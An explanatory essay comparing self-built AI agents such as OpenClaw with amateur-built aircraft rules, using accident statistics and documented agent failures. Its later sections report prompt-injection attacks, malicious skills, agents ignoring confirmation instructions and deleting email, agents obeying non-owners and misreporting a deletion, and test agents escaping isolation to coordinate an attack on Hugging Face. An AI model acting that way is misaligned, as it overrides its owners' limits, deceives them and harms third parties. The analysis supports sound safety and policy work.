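# Safety rules for people who build and modify their own AI agents: lessons from amateur-built aircraft

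## What self-built agents and amateur-built aircraft are

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions. It reads messages, opens web pages, runs commands and sends replies through accounts that someone has connected to it. Most agents come as finished services. A self-built agent is assembled or modified by its user, who runs it under their own control, usually on a home computer or a rented server. The parts are free or cheap, and the user doesn't need anyone's approval before running the agent.

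Aviation has dealt with a similar situation for much longer. An amateur-built aircraft is one whose builders fabricated and assembled most of it themselves, for their own education or recreation. In the United States it can fly legally without the approvals that a factory needs. In exchange, the builder accepts registration, an inspection, a restricted test period and limits that stay with the aircraft afterwards. These aircraft have more accidents than other private aircraft, but the arrangement has lasted since the 1940s, so it is an obvious precedent for anyone writing rules for home-built agents to study. How much of it applies to agents depends first on what agents and aircraft are made of and who builds them.

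### The parts of a self-built agent

The main example here is OpenClaw, a free and open-source agent framework. An agent framework is the software that connects a model to tools, memory and accounts so that it can act. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes a small job that uses most of these parts: an agent watches a parent's inbox for emails from their children's school and sends the parent a Telegram message when homework is due.

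The model does the reading and deciding, but by itself it can only take in text and produce text. The builder either rents a model from a model provider (the company or project that supplies it) or downloads one and runs it at home. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and locally run ones are interchangeable in OpenClaw, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. Renting reduces privacy, because the text of the school's email goes to the provider's servers whenever the agent reads it. Peter Steinberger, who created the framework, wrote on the OpenClaw blog in January 2026, "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data," but that is fully true only with a local model.

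The framework sits between the model and everything else. One process, the Gateway, takes in messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other chat apps and passes them all to the same agent. For each step, the framework assembles a text for the model from the builder's standing instructions, some of the agent's memory, any skills in use, the new message and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. The framework carries out any request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the job is done.

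The actions on that list are called tools. OpenClaw's *Overview* defines a tool as "a typed function the agent can call". One tool runs commands on the computer. Others change files, operate a browser, send messages or schedule work for later. Scheduling lets the agent check the inbox without being asked.

A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives an agent a new ability. In OpenClaw, a skill consists mainly of written instructions, such as a sequence of commands or a routine for sorting receipts, which the framework loads into the text that the model reads. Plugins are a separate kind of add-on and contain code, which can supply new tools. But when an agent can run commands, written instructions can have much the same effect as code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, as packages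 with "broad local system access".

According to its documentation, OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory in a handful of plain text files: one for the user's preferences, one for lasting facts and decisions, and dated notes for each day. The model remembers only what is in these files. The documentation also describes a background process that later distils useful material from the daily notes into the long-term file. Anyone with access to the computer can open the files and read what the agent has retained, though the contents may change from day to day.

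Permissions determine which tools the agent has, which commands need a person's approval, and who may send it messages. The framework removes forbidden tools from the list of available tools before it calls the model, but it is less strict about commands. By default, when the only user is one trusted operator (the person on whose behalf the agent runs, who may not be its builder), OpenClaw runs commands on the host computer without asking first. The maintainers defend this in OpenClaw's *Security trust model* as a deliberate convenience. They also warn that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over its tools. Builders have a reason to grant broad permissions, because OpenClaw is most useful, according to Krebs on Security (2026), when it has "complete access to your digital life".

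"Building" such an agent can mean configuring it, extending it or rewriting its code, in increasing order of work. To configure an agent, the builder installs the framework, picks a model, connects some accounts and sets the permissions. This has become easy, because the current installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models already on the computer, and the user finishes the setup by talking to the agent. Builders can extend the agent with skills, either taken from ClawHub or written for the purpose, and OpenClaw has a workshop for generating and reviewing new ones. They can also rewrite the framework's own code, which its open-source licence permits. By 2 March 2026, OpenClaw had 47,700 forks on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A fork is a copy that its owner is free to alter, but many owners never do, so the number of real rewrites must be much lower.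 Some rewrites are substantial, such as those by developers in China that adapt the framework to the DeepSeek models and to domestic messaging apps.

Whether people rewrite an agent's code or only configure the agent is no longer a reliable sign of their expertise. Krebs on Security reported that Matt Schlicht, who launched Moltbook, a social network for agents, had an OpenClaw agent build the site and said he had not written a single line of code for it. Someone who cannot read a framework's code can likewise ask an agent to change it.

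### OpenClaw's first year

The first recorded change to OpenClaw's code dates from 25 November 2025 (Willison, 2026). Steinberger called it a weekend project, and it began as a relay for WhatsApp messages. It was called Clawdbot for a time, until Anthropic, the maker of Claude, objected to the name. It then became Moltbot for three days and, at the end of January 2026, OpenClaw.

By then it had become popular. The technical publisher O'Reilly reports that it gained 25,000 GitHub stars in one day. Steinberger counted more than 100,000 when he announced the final name, Fortune (2026) gave 145,000 for early February, and Willison reported 196,000 stars and 600 contributors less than three months after the first change. A star is a kind of public bookmark, so these figures measure attention and can't show how many agents were running. In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI, and the project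 moved to a foundation. The framework maintainers, the people who publish and update it, are now that foundation and a large body of volunteers.

The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. According to Rudolph, it includes more than 16,000 sets of changes from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. Besides the easier installation, it brought tighter controls over who can trigger an agent, what it can access and where its code runs. Early versions had major security flaws, and Dotson (2026), in *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*, adds that users still have to secure their own installations against the open internet. OpenClaw also has competitors now, so a rule that named a single framework would already be too narrow. NanoClaw, for example, runs agents inside containers, which are walled-off compartments of a computer, and the Chinese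 companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw itself.

### What counts as an amateur-built aircraft

In *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft*, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires the applicant to give evidence that an individual or group fabricated and assembled more than half of the aircraft, that the project was for education and recreation, and that the aircraft meets acceptable aeronautical standards and practices. The first requirement is the major portion rule, which most builders know as the 51-percent rule.

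The rule concerns who does the building work, so the design and many of the parts can come from someone else. The FAA's *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2009), a guide for builders, lets them buy engines, propellers, landing gear, wheels and instruments on the open market. An owner cannot alter or rebuild a certified factory aircraft and present the result as amateur-built. The usual idea of a self-built agent is broader, because it includes agents that the user has only modified.

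The guide sets out the US procedure in this order:

1. Build. The FAA suggests that builders talk to its local office first. It does not check the quality of the work during construction, so builders keep a log with photographs and ask mechanics or experienced volunteers to look at each stage.
2. Register. The FAA recommends doing this 60 to 120 days before the aircraft is finished.
3. Mark. The builder puts the required identification on the aircraft.
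4. Apply. The application goes in with the builder's log, photographs or drawings, and a notarized statement that amateurs did the major portion of the work.
5. Inspection. The FAA examines the aircraft and decides whether it is eligible.
6. Certificate. The FAA issues a special airworthiness certificate in the experimental category. Attached to it are operating limitations, the conditions on how and where that individual aircraft may fly.
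7. Flight test. During this period, Phase I, the aircraft flies under specific restrictions while the builder shows that it is capable of safe flight.
8. Ordinary use. More liberal limitations then take effect for Phase II, and the owner operates and maintains the aircraft under them.

The certificate comes before the flight test, so it does not show that the aircraft flies well. It permits someone, normally the builder, to find that out under restrictions. The FAA's own role is small. It may look inside the structure before the builder covers it, but only to check who did the work. Otherwise it relies on one inspection and the builder's records.

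In the 1920s Americans built aircraft at home from mail-order plans, using engines from motorcycles and Ford cars. Interest peaked in the years after Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight of 1927. Many of the designers and pilots had taught themselves, and their accidents brought public condemnation and then regulation. Federal standards for design, stress analysis and materials all but ended the hobby in the 1930s, except in niches such as racing and for a while in Oregon, which had its own licensing law. The federal rules that followed the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 made no provision for amateurs. In 1946 George Bogardus, an Oregon aviator who published a newsletter for home builders, drove to Washington to take their case to the Civil Aeronautics Board. That October the board admitted home-built aircraft to the existing experimental category, which manufacturers had mostly used for prototypes.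 It asked for a federal inspection, registration and an "EXPERIMENTAL" placard near the cockpit. Bogardus then flew a small homebuilt, Little Gee Bee, from Oregon to the capital in 1947, 1948 and 1951 to show what such aircraft could do and to win better terms, including a longer registration period. By 1952 the government's manual contained provisions for amateur builders that the FAA was still citing in 2009.

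### Matching the parts

An agent framework corresponds to an aircraft kit. In both cases, a specialist does the design and supplies most of the parts, and the amateur puts them together. The FAA evaluates kits and publishes a list of those that leave enough of the work to the amateur, so one evaluation covers every builder who buys the same kit. Framework maintainers can also affect many builders at once, because their default settings apply to everyone who installs the software and doesn't change them.

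The model in a self-built agent is comparable to the engine in an amateur-built aircraft. Most amateur-built aircraft use engines that are identical or similar to those in certified aircraft, though the FAA only recommends approved components and accepts any choice of engine. Likewise, a self-built agent can run on the same model as a commercial assistant. The comparison is weaker for ownership, because a builder who buys an engine keeps it, while the provider of a rented model can change it or stop supplying it.

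Skills are like parts from other workshops. The FAA tells builders not to use materials of unknown identity or quality, and a skill from an unknown author on a public marketplace may well be unknown in both respects. An agent's permissions are partly like an aircraft's operating limitations. A major difference is that the FAA writes the limitations, while an agent's builder sets the permissions and can loosen them at any time. A capability limit is a rule that restricts what an agent may do or reach, such as a spending ceiling or a ban on certain commands. It is closer to an operating limitation when someone other than the builder imposes it.

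Amateur-built aircraft and self-built agents both put some of the risk on people who never agreed to take part. The aircraft share the air with other traffic and fly over other people's houses, while the agents send people messages, use other people's websites and pay through banks. A single agency regulates US airspace, but online services have many owners. Each platform, bank, host or model provider that can refuse an agent access is a gatekeeper service, and each can set its own terms.

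Four other differences affect almost any rule that a regulator might borrow. The pilot of an amateur-built aircraft risks their own life, while the operator of an agent does not. Agents can be copied for free. They also change daily. Rudolph writes that OpenClaw's maintainers had shipped 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0. An agent's memory files also change with use, even when the software stays the same. Finally, agents face attackers. In a common attack called prompt injection, a stranger places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the stranger's instructions. On the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

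### An example agent

In this invented example, a woman runs an OpenClaw agent on a spare laptop at home. The agent uses a rented model, reads her email, sends email in her name, and can run commands on the laptop. She has installed three skills, each written by a different stranger, for comparing prices, filing invoices and booking appointments. She lets the agent spend up to 200 dollars a month.

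She has configured and extended this agent without changing the framework's code, and she is both its builder and its operator. The framework maintainers, the model provider, the three skill authors, her email host and the bank behind the payments each supply or handle some part of it. None of them has seen the whole agent, and no public body knows it exists. Anyone who has her email address can send it text.

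## What the accident record of amateur-built aircraft shows

Unlike the agent in that example, an amateur-built aircraft normally appears in a public register, and federal investigators open a file when it crashes. Anyone thinking of copying the aircraft rule can therefore check how it has worked. Amateur-built aircraft clearly crash more often than comparable factory-built ones. The size of the difference depends on what the accidents are divided by, and the records provide much less evidence about how many of the extra accidents better rules would prevent.

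### How the NTSB compared the two fleets

The fullest account is *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates US transport accidents and is independent of the FAA, so it was not judging its own rules. It used four sources. The first was accident files from 2001 to 2010, which it combined with FAA estimates of fleet size and flying hours. Those files often did not show whether the pilot had built or bought the aircraft, or whether the flight was a test, so investigators collected extra details on every amateur-built accident in the country in 2011. There were 224, involving 227 aircraft, because three were collisions between two amateur-built aircraft. To learn about owners who had not crashed, the NTSB used a survey with 4,923 usable responses, run that summer by the Experimental Aircraft Association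 (EAA), an organisation of amateur builders and pilots. The fourth source was interviews with FAA officials, builders, kit makers and owners' clubs.

Amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10 percent of the aircraft in US general aviation (roughly, civil flying other than airline and charter flights) and flew about 4 percent of its hours. In 2011 they had about 15 percent of its accidents and 21 percent of its fatal ones. Taken at face value, these shares mean that an hour in an amateur-built aircraft was about four times as likely to end in an accident as an hour in the rest of general aviation, and more than six times as likely to end in a fatal one. But the rest of general aviation includes business jets with professional crews, which are a poor comparison for hobbyists in two-seaters. The NTSB therefore chose a narrower comparison group, limited to personal and business flights in aircraft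 that were not amateur-built: single-engine piston aeroplanes, piston helicopters, balloons and gliders. The rates for 2010 were as follows.

| Measure, 2010 | Amateur-built | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 21.17 | 9.49 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 5.27 | 1.56 | 3.4 |
| Accidents per 1,000 active aircraft | 9.07 | 5.54 | 1.6 |
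| Fatal accidents per 1,000 active aircraft | 2.26 | 0.91 | 2.5 |

The size of the gap in accident rates depends on the exposure measure, which is the amount of use against which accidents are counted. The gap is smaller per aircraft than per flight hour because amateur-built aircraft fly less, about 42 hours each in 2010 against 58 for the comparison group. The hourly rate is more relevant to a pilot deciding whether to go flying, while the rate per aircraft is more relevant to a regulator estimating how many accidents another thousand amateur-built aircraft would bring. Landings might be a better measure than either, because about two thirds of the aircraft in the 2011 accidents were taking off, climbing away, approaching or landing, and an aircraft that makes short local flights does more of that in every hour. The study does not report rates per landing.

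The year 2010 was also better than most. Over the decade, amateur-built aircraft had 2.5 to 3 times the comparison group's hourly accident rate, and their fatal accident rate averaged about four times as high. The NTSB thought its method probably overstated the comparison group's accident rate, which would mean the true gap was wider.

### Engines, handling and first flights

By either measure, the gap is widest for fatal accidents. About a quarter of the amateur-built accidents in 2010 killed someone, compared with a sixth in the comparison group. The NTSB traces much of this to the kinds of accident involved. From 2001 to 2010, engine failure and loss of control in flight each accounted for about 23 percent of amateur-built accidents, against about 14 percent each in the comparison group. Accidents in factory-built aircraft more often involved hitting an obstacle or losing control on the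 ground. Among fatal accidents, loss of control in flight made up 44 percent for amateur-built aircraft and 30 percent for the others. Weather accounted for only 3 percent of fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft, against 16 percent in the comparison group, probably because fewer amateur-built aircraft are allowed to fly in cloud. Structural failure was uncommon.

The engine failures of 2011 affected 57 aircraft and mostly had mundane causes. Converted car engines accounted for 23 percent of the failures but only 15 percent of the accident aircraft. Engines of certified types still accounted for 40 percent of the failures. The fault was often in the installation or later work on the engine, such as a badly fitted coolant hose, loose spark plugs, or an oil line that had worn through against a misplaced clamp. In April 2011 a new RV-10, a popular kit aeroplane, caught fire in the air over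 Ohio after about four hours of total flying time. The pilot put the fire out and landed in a pasture. Investigators found a loose fitting in the fuel line. Self-built agents could fail in a similar way if a builder connects a sound framework to a sound model incorrectly.

Loss of control has more to do with the pilot. Pilots in amateur-built accidents had a median of 1,000 flight hours, more than the 810 in the comparison group. But they had only 61 hours in the type of aircraft they crashed, compared with 152 for the comparison group. An amateur-built aircraft may handle differently from anything its pilot has flown before, and sometimes differently from another aircraft built from the same kit.

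This helps to explain why so many accidents happen early. Of the amateur-built accident aircraft with known airframe hours, 9 percent had flown for less than ten hours in total, compared with 0.3 percent in the comparison group. Of the 227 amateur-built aircraft in accidents in 2011, 102 belonged to the people who had built them, and ten of those crashed on their very first flight. Later buyers owned the other 125, and 14 of these crashed on the first flight after the purchase, killing six people in total. In five of the 14 accidents, the pilot in command was someone other than the new owner, such as a ferry pilot or an instructor. First flights accounted for about a tenth of the accidents among both builders and buyers, although an owner makes dozens or hundreds of flights.

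The early accidents of new aircraft are partly a sign that the Phase I rule works. During Phase I tests, the aircraft must stay away from populated areas and can't carry passengers. This doesn't remove the danger, but it limits who is exposed to it. Thirty-four of the 2011 accidents happened in Phase I, according to the study's detailed chapter (32 according to its summary), and the pilot was alone in all but two of them. A second owner's first flight normally has no such protection, because a sale doesn't restart the test period.

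The NTSB said in its full study that the available data could not settle whether second owners are more dangerous than builders. Second owners had 55 percent of the accident aircraft in 2011 but were only about 24 percent of the people who answered the EAA survey. However, the survey was voluntary, and nobody knows how many hours each group flew. In its three-page summary for pilots, the NTSB was less careful and said that later owners had a higher accident rate in their initial flying.

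The study's evidence on training has a similar problem. In the survey, 58 percent of builders said they had trained for their new aircraft before first flying it. Investigators found evidence of training in only 8 percent of the accident cases, and it was usually an insurer's requirement to train, which doesn't show that the pilot did. The two percentages are therefore weak evidence that training helps, although it probably does, given how little time the accident pilots had flown that type of aircraft.

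### Australia, Canada and Britain

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Amateur-built aircraft* (2013) covers 212 accidents in single-engine amateur-built aeroplanes between 1988 and 2010. It found that in private flying, these aeroplanes had 4.93 accidents per 10,000 hours, more than three times the rate of 1.45 for factory-built aeroplanes. Accidents that killed or seriously injured someone were over five times as frequent (1.27 against 0.22). This second ratio is not directly comparable with the American one for fatal accidents, because serious injuries account for much of it.

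The ATSB matched nearly every amateur-built accident with up to three accidents in factory-built aircraft of similar wing loading and landing energy, on the same type of flight where possible. Mechanical trouble preceded half of the amateur-built accidents and most often involved the engine or fuel system, while structural failure was rare. Pilots in the amateur-built group had twice the total experience of those in the factory-built group (a median of 782 hours against 383) but only a third of the experience in type (33.5 hours against 103.5). About 31 percent of the amateur-built accidents happened in the first 40 hours of an aircraft's life, so more than two thirds came after a typical test period would have ended. These results closely resemble the American ones, and the two agencies worked from separate records, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of American record-keeping.

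Australia also comes closest to a test of the rules themselves. In 1998 it introduced an experimental certificate modelled on the American one, alongside an older scheme for accepting amateur-built aircraft. Amateur-built flying then grew quickly, and its accident rate fell from 6.5 per 10,000 hours in the first half of the study to 3.3 in the second, while the factory-built rate fell from 1.7 to 1.2. The earlier amateur-built figure includes a very bad run from 1991 to 1993. Without those three years it is 4.8, and the amateur-built rate is a little under three times the factory-built rate both before and after the change. Aircraft under the old scheme also kept flying, and the ATSB had no separate hours for the two schemes, so it could not tell which was safer. About the most one can conclude is that adopting American-style rules did not lead to an obvious rise in the accident rate.

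Canada and Britain would be better test cases because both supervise builders more closely than the United States does. Canada, for example, inspects the structure before the builder covers it. The NTSB describes these rules and recommends adopting some of them, but it gives no accident rates for either country, so its argument for closer inspection and testing is based on the causes of American accidents.

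### Fatal accidents since 2011

The number of fatal accidents fell by nearly half between 2011 and fiscal 2024, but did not fall further in fiscal 2025. The 2011 investigations covered 54 fatal accidents. The later counts follow the US federal fiscal year, which ends in September. Kitplanes' *EAB Accident Rate Drops to Historic Lows* gives 51 for fiscal 2014 and 40 for fiscal 2015, and AviationPros' *Experimental Category Fatal Accident Total Drops Again* gives 33 for fiscal 2021. The EAA's initial figure for fiscal 2024 was 29, and EAA (2026) reports the same number for fiscal 2025.

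Some of the more optimistic statements about these figures cover all experimental aircraft, including racing and exhibition types. The FAA sets a yearly "not-to-exceed" number for fatal accidents in this wider group, based on an average of the previous three years. In fiscal 2025 there were 42 fatal accidents, one below the limit. The EAA treats this as part of a continued decline, but its initial count for the year before was 37.

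A falling count doesn't show that the gap between amateur-built aircraft and other private aircraft has narrowed, because other private flying has become safer too. *Fatal Accident Reduction* (Elliott, 2026) reports that all of US general aviation had 0.61 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2025, the lowest rate in its history, though the FAA had not yet finalized the figure. To match that rate with 29 fatal accidents, amateur-built aircraft would have had to fly about 4.8 million hours, more than five times the FAA's estimate for 2010. A large gap almost certainly remains. If amateur-built aircraft flew only as much as in 2010, their fatal accident rate would now be about 3.2 per 100,000 hours, down from 5.27, and it would be lower if they flew more. Without current hourly rates for both groups, we can't tell whether they have improved faster than similar factory-built aircraft. The 0.61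 figure can't be used as the factory-built rate, because it includes business jets.

### How far to trust the numbers

The flying hours are the weakest part of this comparison, because the FAA estimates them from a voluntary survey of registered owners without checking the aircraft's hour meters. But for the fatal accident rates to have been equal in 2010, amateur-built aircraft would have had to fly about 3 million hours instead of the estimated 0.9 million. That is about 143 hours per aircraft, which is hard to believe for a hobby fleet. It is therefore fairly certain that a gap exists, although its exact size is unclear.

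Labelling errors affect the accident counts. When the NTSB checked its files for 2001 to 2010 against registration documents, it found that missing or incorrect records had hidden the fact that 324 accident aircraft were not amateur-built and that 46 others were. Most of the errors came from 2007 to 2009, when a new category of light-sport aircraft confused owners and inspectors. AOPA, a US pilots' association, reported 226 accidents in amateur-built aeroplanes for 2008, their highest share of accident aircraft in ten years. The NTSB's corrections removed 48 accidents from its own total for that year, so labelling errors probably caused part of the apparent rise. Correcting the whole decade lowered the calculated accident rates only slightly. Builders can also register themselves as the manufacturer and make up a model name, which makes it hard to compare the safety of different kit designs.

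Even perfect counts would not show how many accidents the present rules prevent, because no country has run the same fleet, with the same pilots, under no rules. Comparing amateur-built with factory-built aircraft does not isolate the effect of lighter regulation either, because the pilots, the engines and the kind of flying also differ.

According to the ATSB, the certification rules for amateur-built aircraft are meant to protect third parties, but the headline rates in both studies combine bystanders with the people on board, who knowingly got into the aircraft. A regime could therefore have a high accident rate and still protect third parties well. One hint of this is that mid-air collisions made up less than 1 percent of American amateur-built accidents from 2001 to 2010.

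### An accepted price or a neglected risk

One view is that people knowingly accept the extra accidents in return for the freedom to build their own aircraft. Builders choose the hobby, the test period keeps passengers out of the aircraft during the most dangerous hours, and the number of fatal accidents has fallen by almost half since 2011. The EAA quotes Sean Elliott, its vice president of advocacy and safety, who attributes the improvement to a "safety mindset" that uses "education rather than regulation". Volunteer advisers and training programmes may well have helped. But general aviation overall also reached a record low, which suggests that part of the improvement had causes common to all private pilots.

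The opposing view is that the regime leaves known risks in place. The NTSB found that the gap stayed roughly constant through a decade in which regulators knew that engines fail early and that first flights go wrong. Builders themselves certify that they have finished the flight tests. Consent is also less complete than the first view implies. The 227 aircraft in the 2011 accidents had 300 people on board, so at least 73 were passengers or second pilots. Most of the aircraft also belonged to owners who had not built them and could not know them as the builder did.

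The record supports each view on a different point. It gives no reason to think that amateurs should stop building aircraft, or that a home builder must meet a factory's standard before flying alone over empty country. How much risk such a pilot may take is a question of values that can't be settled with accident rates. But checking for a loose fuel fitting takes little effort and doesn't limit the freedom that draws people to the hobby. The case for change is strongest where an easy precaution would help prevent a common type of accident, or where someone other than the builder is at risk. The first flight after a sale meets both conditions, and in 2011 more accidents happened on these flights than on the first flights of new aircraft.

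## What goes wrong with self-built agents, and how to count it

Investigators could single out the first flight after a sale because they had a file on every crash and an estimate of the hours flown. Nobody has either for self-built agents. Security companies, academics and owners have documented many separate failures, most of which are of four kinds: strangers gain access to the agent's controls, the framework has a flaw, a skill is malicious, or the agent does damage that its owner didn't intend. These cases show what can go wrong but not how often it happens.

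### Exposed instances

An exposed instance is a running agent whose control interface anyone can reach from the public internet. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, records a case from January 2026 in which a security researcher found hundreds of them. The researcher read the credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher also typed requests into the agent's chat window and so gained full control of the container it ran in.

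*OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, traces how owners get into this position. An owner rents a cheap server to use the agent from anywhere. OpenClaw blocks the first attempt to connect because it trusts only the machine it runs on. The frustrated owner then switches off a check on which devices may connect, or puts the agent behind a relay that makes outside connections look local. In early 2026, OpenClaw still required a password or token when the device check was off, but it accepted the single letter "a".

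An intruder can harm an agent's owner and also the owner's contacts, who never chose to run an agent. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security, said that an intruder could read months of private messages, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and change what the owner sees. An owner who sees altered messages may never learn that there is anything to report.

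### Flaws in the framework

A fault in the framework's code can expose even a careful owner to attack. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* describes one from January 2026, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An attacker could craft a web link that silently copied the agent's access token, and then take over the Gateway. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and OpenClaw later released a patch. The flaw put owners at risk and, through their accounts, the people they dealt with, but TechTarget doesn't name anyone who lost anything.

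A flaw like this is in every copy of the affected version, much as a design fault is in every aircraft built from the same kit. A patch removes it only where owners install it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year for exposed servers running Ollama, a program that runs AI models on the user's own machine. For five known vulnerabilities, owners upgraded in place at only 0.43 to 2.90 percent of the addresses with an affected version. The software in use got newer mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with later versions. Ollama isn't an agent framework, and OpenClaw's owners may update more readily, but a regulator shouldn't assume this.

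### Malicious skills

In February 2026 the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 12 percent of the marketplace at the time. According to TechTarget, they posed as productivity and cryptocurrency tools and installed programs that stole browser passwords, access keys and crypto wallets. The direct victims were the owners who installed them, but a stolen password for an employer's system would also expose the employer. Within 15 days the researchers' count had more than doubled. ClawHub has since added automated scanning, but *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more cases in June, including two skills that stole data from Macs.

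Koi's 12 percent is a share of listings, so it doesn't mean one installed skill in eight was malicious. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that a tenth of the skills on ClawHub received 47 percent of the downloads.

The number of skills counted as malicious also depends on which scanner or reviewer judges them. ClawHub had 68,096 listings by July 2026. Xiong and Zhang compared three automated scanners on 61,990 listings in their June data and found that the scanners disagreed about 23,702 of them. Two human reviewers then judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They marked any skill that raised a concern worth a person's attention, which is a broader test than malice. Each scanner caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills the reviewers marked, so a count taken from one scanner could miss many skills that need a closer look.

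### Damage the owner did not intend

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting on an email inbox. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The incident harmed only the owner and involved no attacker.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) published the fullest study of such failures, *Agents of Chaos*. They set up OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines with working email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access. Some agents ran on Claude Opus and others on Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. They found at least ten significant security breaches.

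In one case, a researcher asked an agent they didn't own to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After checking twice with the researcher, but not with its owner, it wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the provider's mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software. In another case, a non-owner said a request was urgent and obtained a list of 124 email records, then the text of nine emails unrelated to the request. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in an email, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when someone asked for the whole email. If the data had been real, the owner's correspondents would have been harmed as well as the owner.

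The agents resisted some attempts, such as when they recognised instructions hidden in a broadcast message and refused to help forge email. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures exist, and did not estimate how often they happen. The agents had few restrictions and the testers were trying to break them, so a failure rate from this study would be a poor guide to the rate in an ordinary household. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, and nobody has published a repeat of the experiment with current models on the same set-up.

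### Accidents and attacks

Amateur-built aircraft fail through mistakes, wear and bad luck, mostly one at a time, so one year's accident rate is a fair guide to the next. Some agents fail this way too, as Yue's did, but people also attack agents, and they can do it through anything an agent reads.

Simon Willison, a software developer, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. The agent in the invented example, which reads a woman's email and replies in her name, has all three as soon as a stranger writes to her.

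Krebs on Security describes a prompt injection that reached much further. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort incoming problem reports. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but included an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get malicious software into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it. The agent framework harmed these people even though they were neither builders nor operators.

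Attackers also search for agents directly. Cruz quotes researchers who put a decoy on OpenClaw's usual network port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the model and attacked the Gateway directly, with commands that matched its source code. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, saw lighter traffic on a decoy of its own. It logged 52 queries between 10 March and 13 April 2026, in a search that covered several AI tools besides OpenClaw.

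Attacks weaken the link between use and accidents on which aviation statistics depend. Once an attacker knows of a flaw, thousands of agents can fail in an afternoon, even though none of them has changed and nobody is using them more. A year with few failures may only mean that nobody has yet found the agents worth attacking. Any count should therefore record attacks separately from accidents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

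In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that, according to researchers, the agents had also reached at least a dozen other sites.

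This is probably the best-known agent incident of the year, but it doesn't belong in a count of self-built agents. The builder was a laboratory testing its own systems, so no rule for home builders would have applied. Including it would be like counting a manufacturer's test-flight crash as an amateur-built aircraft accident. The Cline attack is harder to classify, because a company ran the agent that was tricked, but the software that ended up on people's computers was a framework for home builders. A sensible record would list it under attacks on companies and note the framework involved.

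### How many instances are exposed

The most quoted count of exposed OpenClaw instances is Bitsight's. Cruz explains that Bitsight scanned the whole internet once a day for OpenClaw and its earlier names on the default port, and counted more than 30,000 distinct instances over the whole period. TechTarget gives 679 instances on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February, and its wording wrongly suggests that all 31,674 were online at once. Adoption was growing quickly, but Bitsight's count is a running total, which can only rise, so the two figures exaggerate the growth in the number online.

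Other counts vary widely. Censys, which indexes devices on the internet, published its count in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reported two February counts by the security company SecurityScorecard. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives the result of a Censys search and the query used. Claw Times relayed the largest figure, which a Cato Networks executive got from a Censys search during a press interview. Bitsight's dashboard, *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, gives country figures for the summer that imply the totals below.

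| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 8 February | TechTarget | 31,674 | Distinct instances seen over 13 days |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages titled with either of the project's earlier names |
| February | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 internet addresses |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | Internet-facing instances, from SecurityScorecard |
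| Late March | Claw Times | About 500,000 | Results of a live search during an interview |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances with a scan dated within about a day |
| June | Bitsight | About 96,000 | Observations on the dashboard |
| Late July | Bitsight | About 70,000 | Observations on the dashboard |

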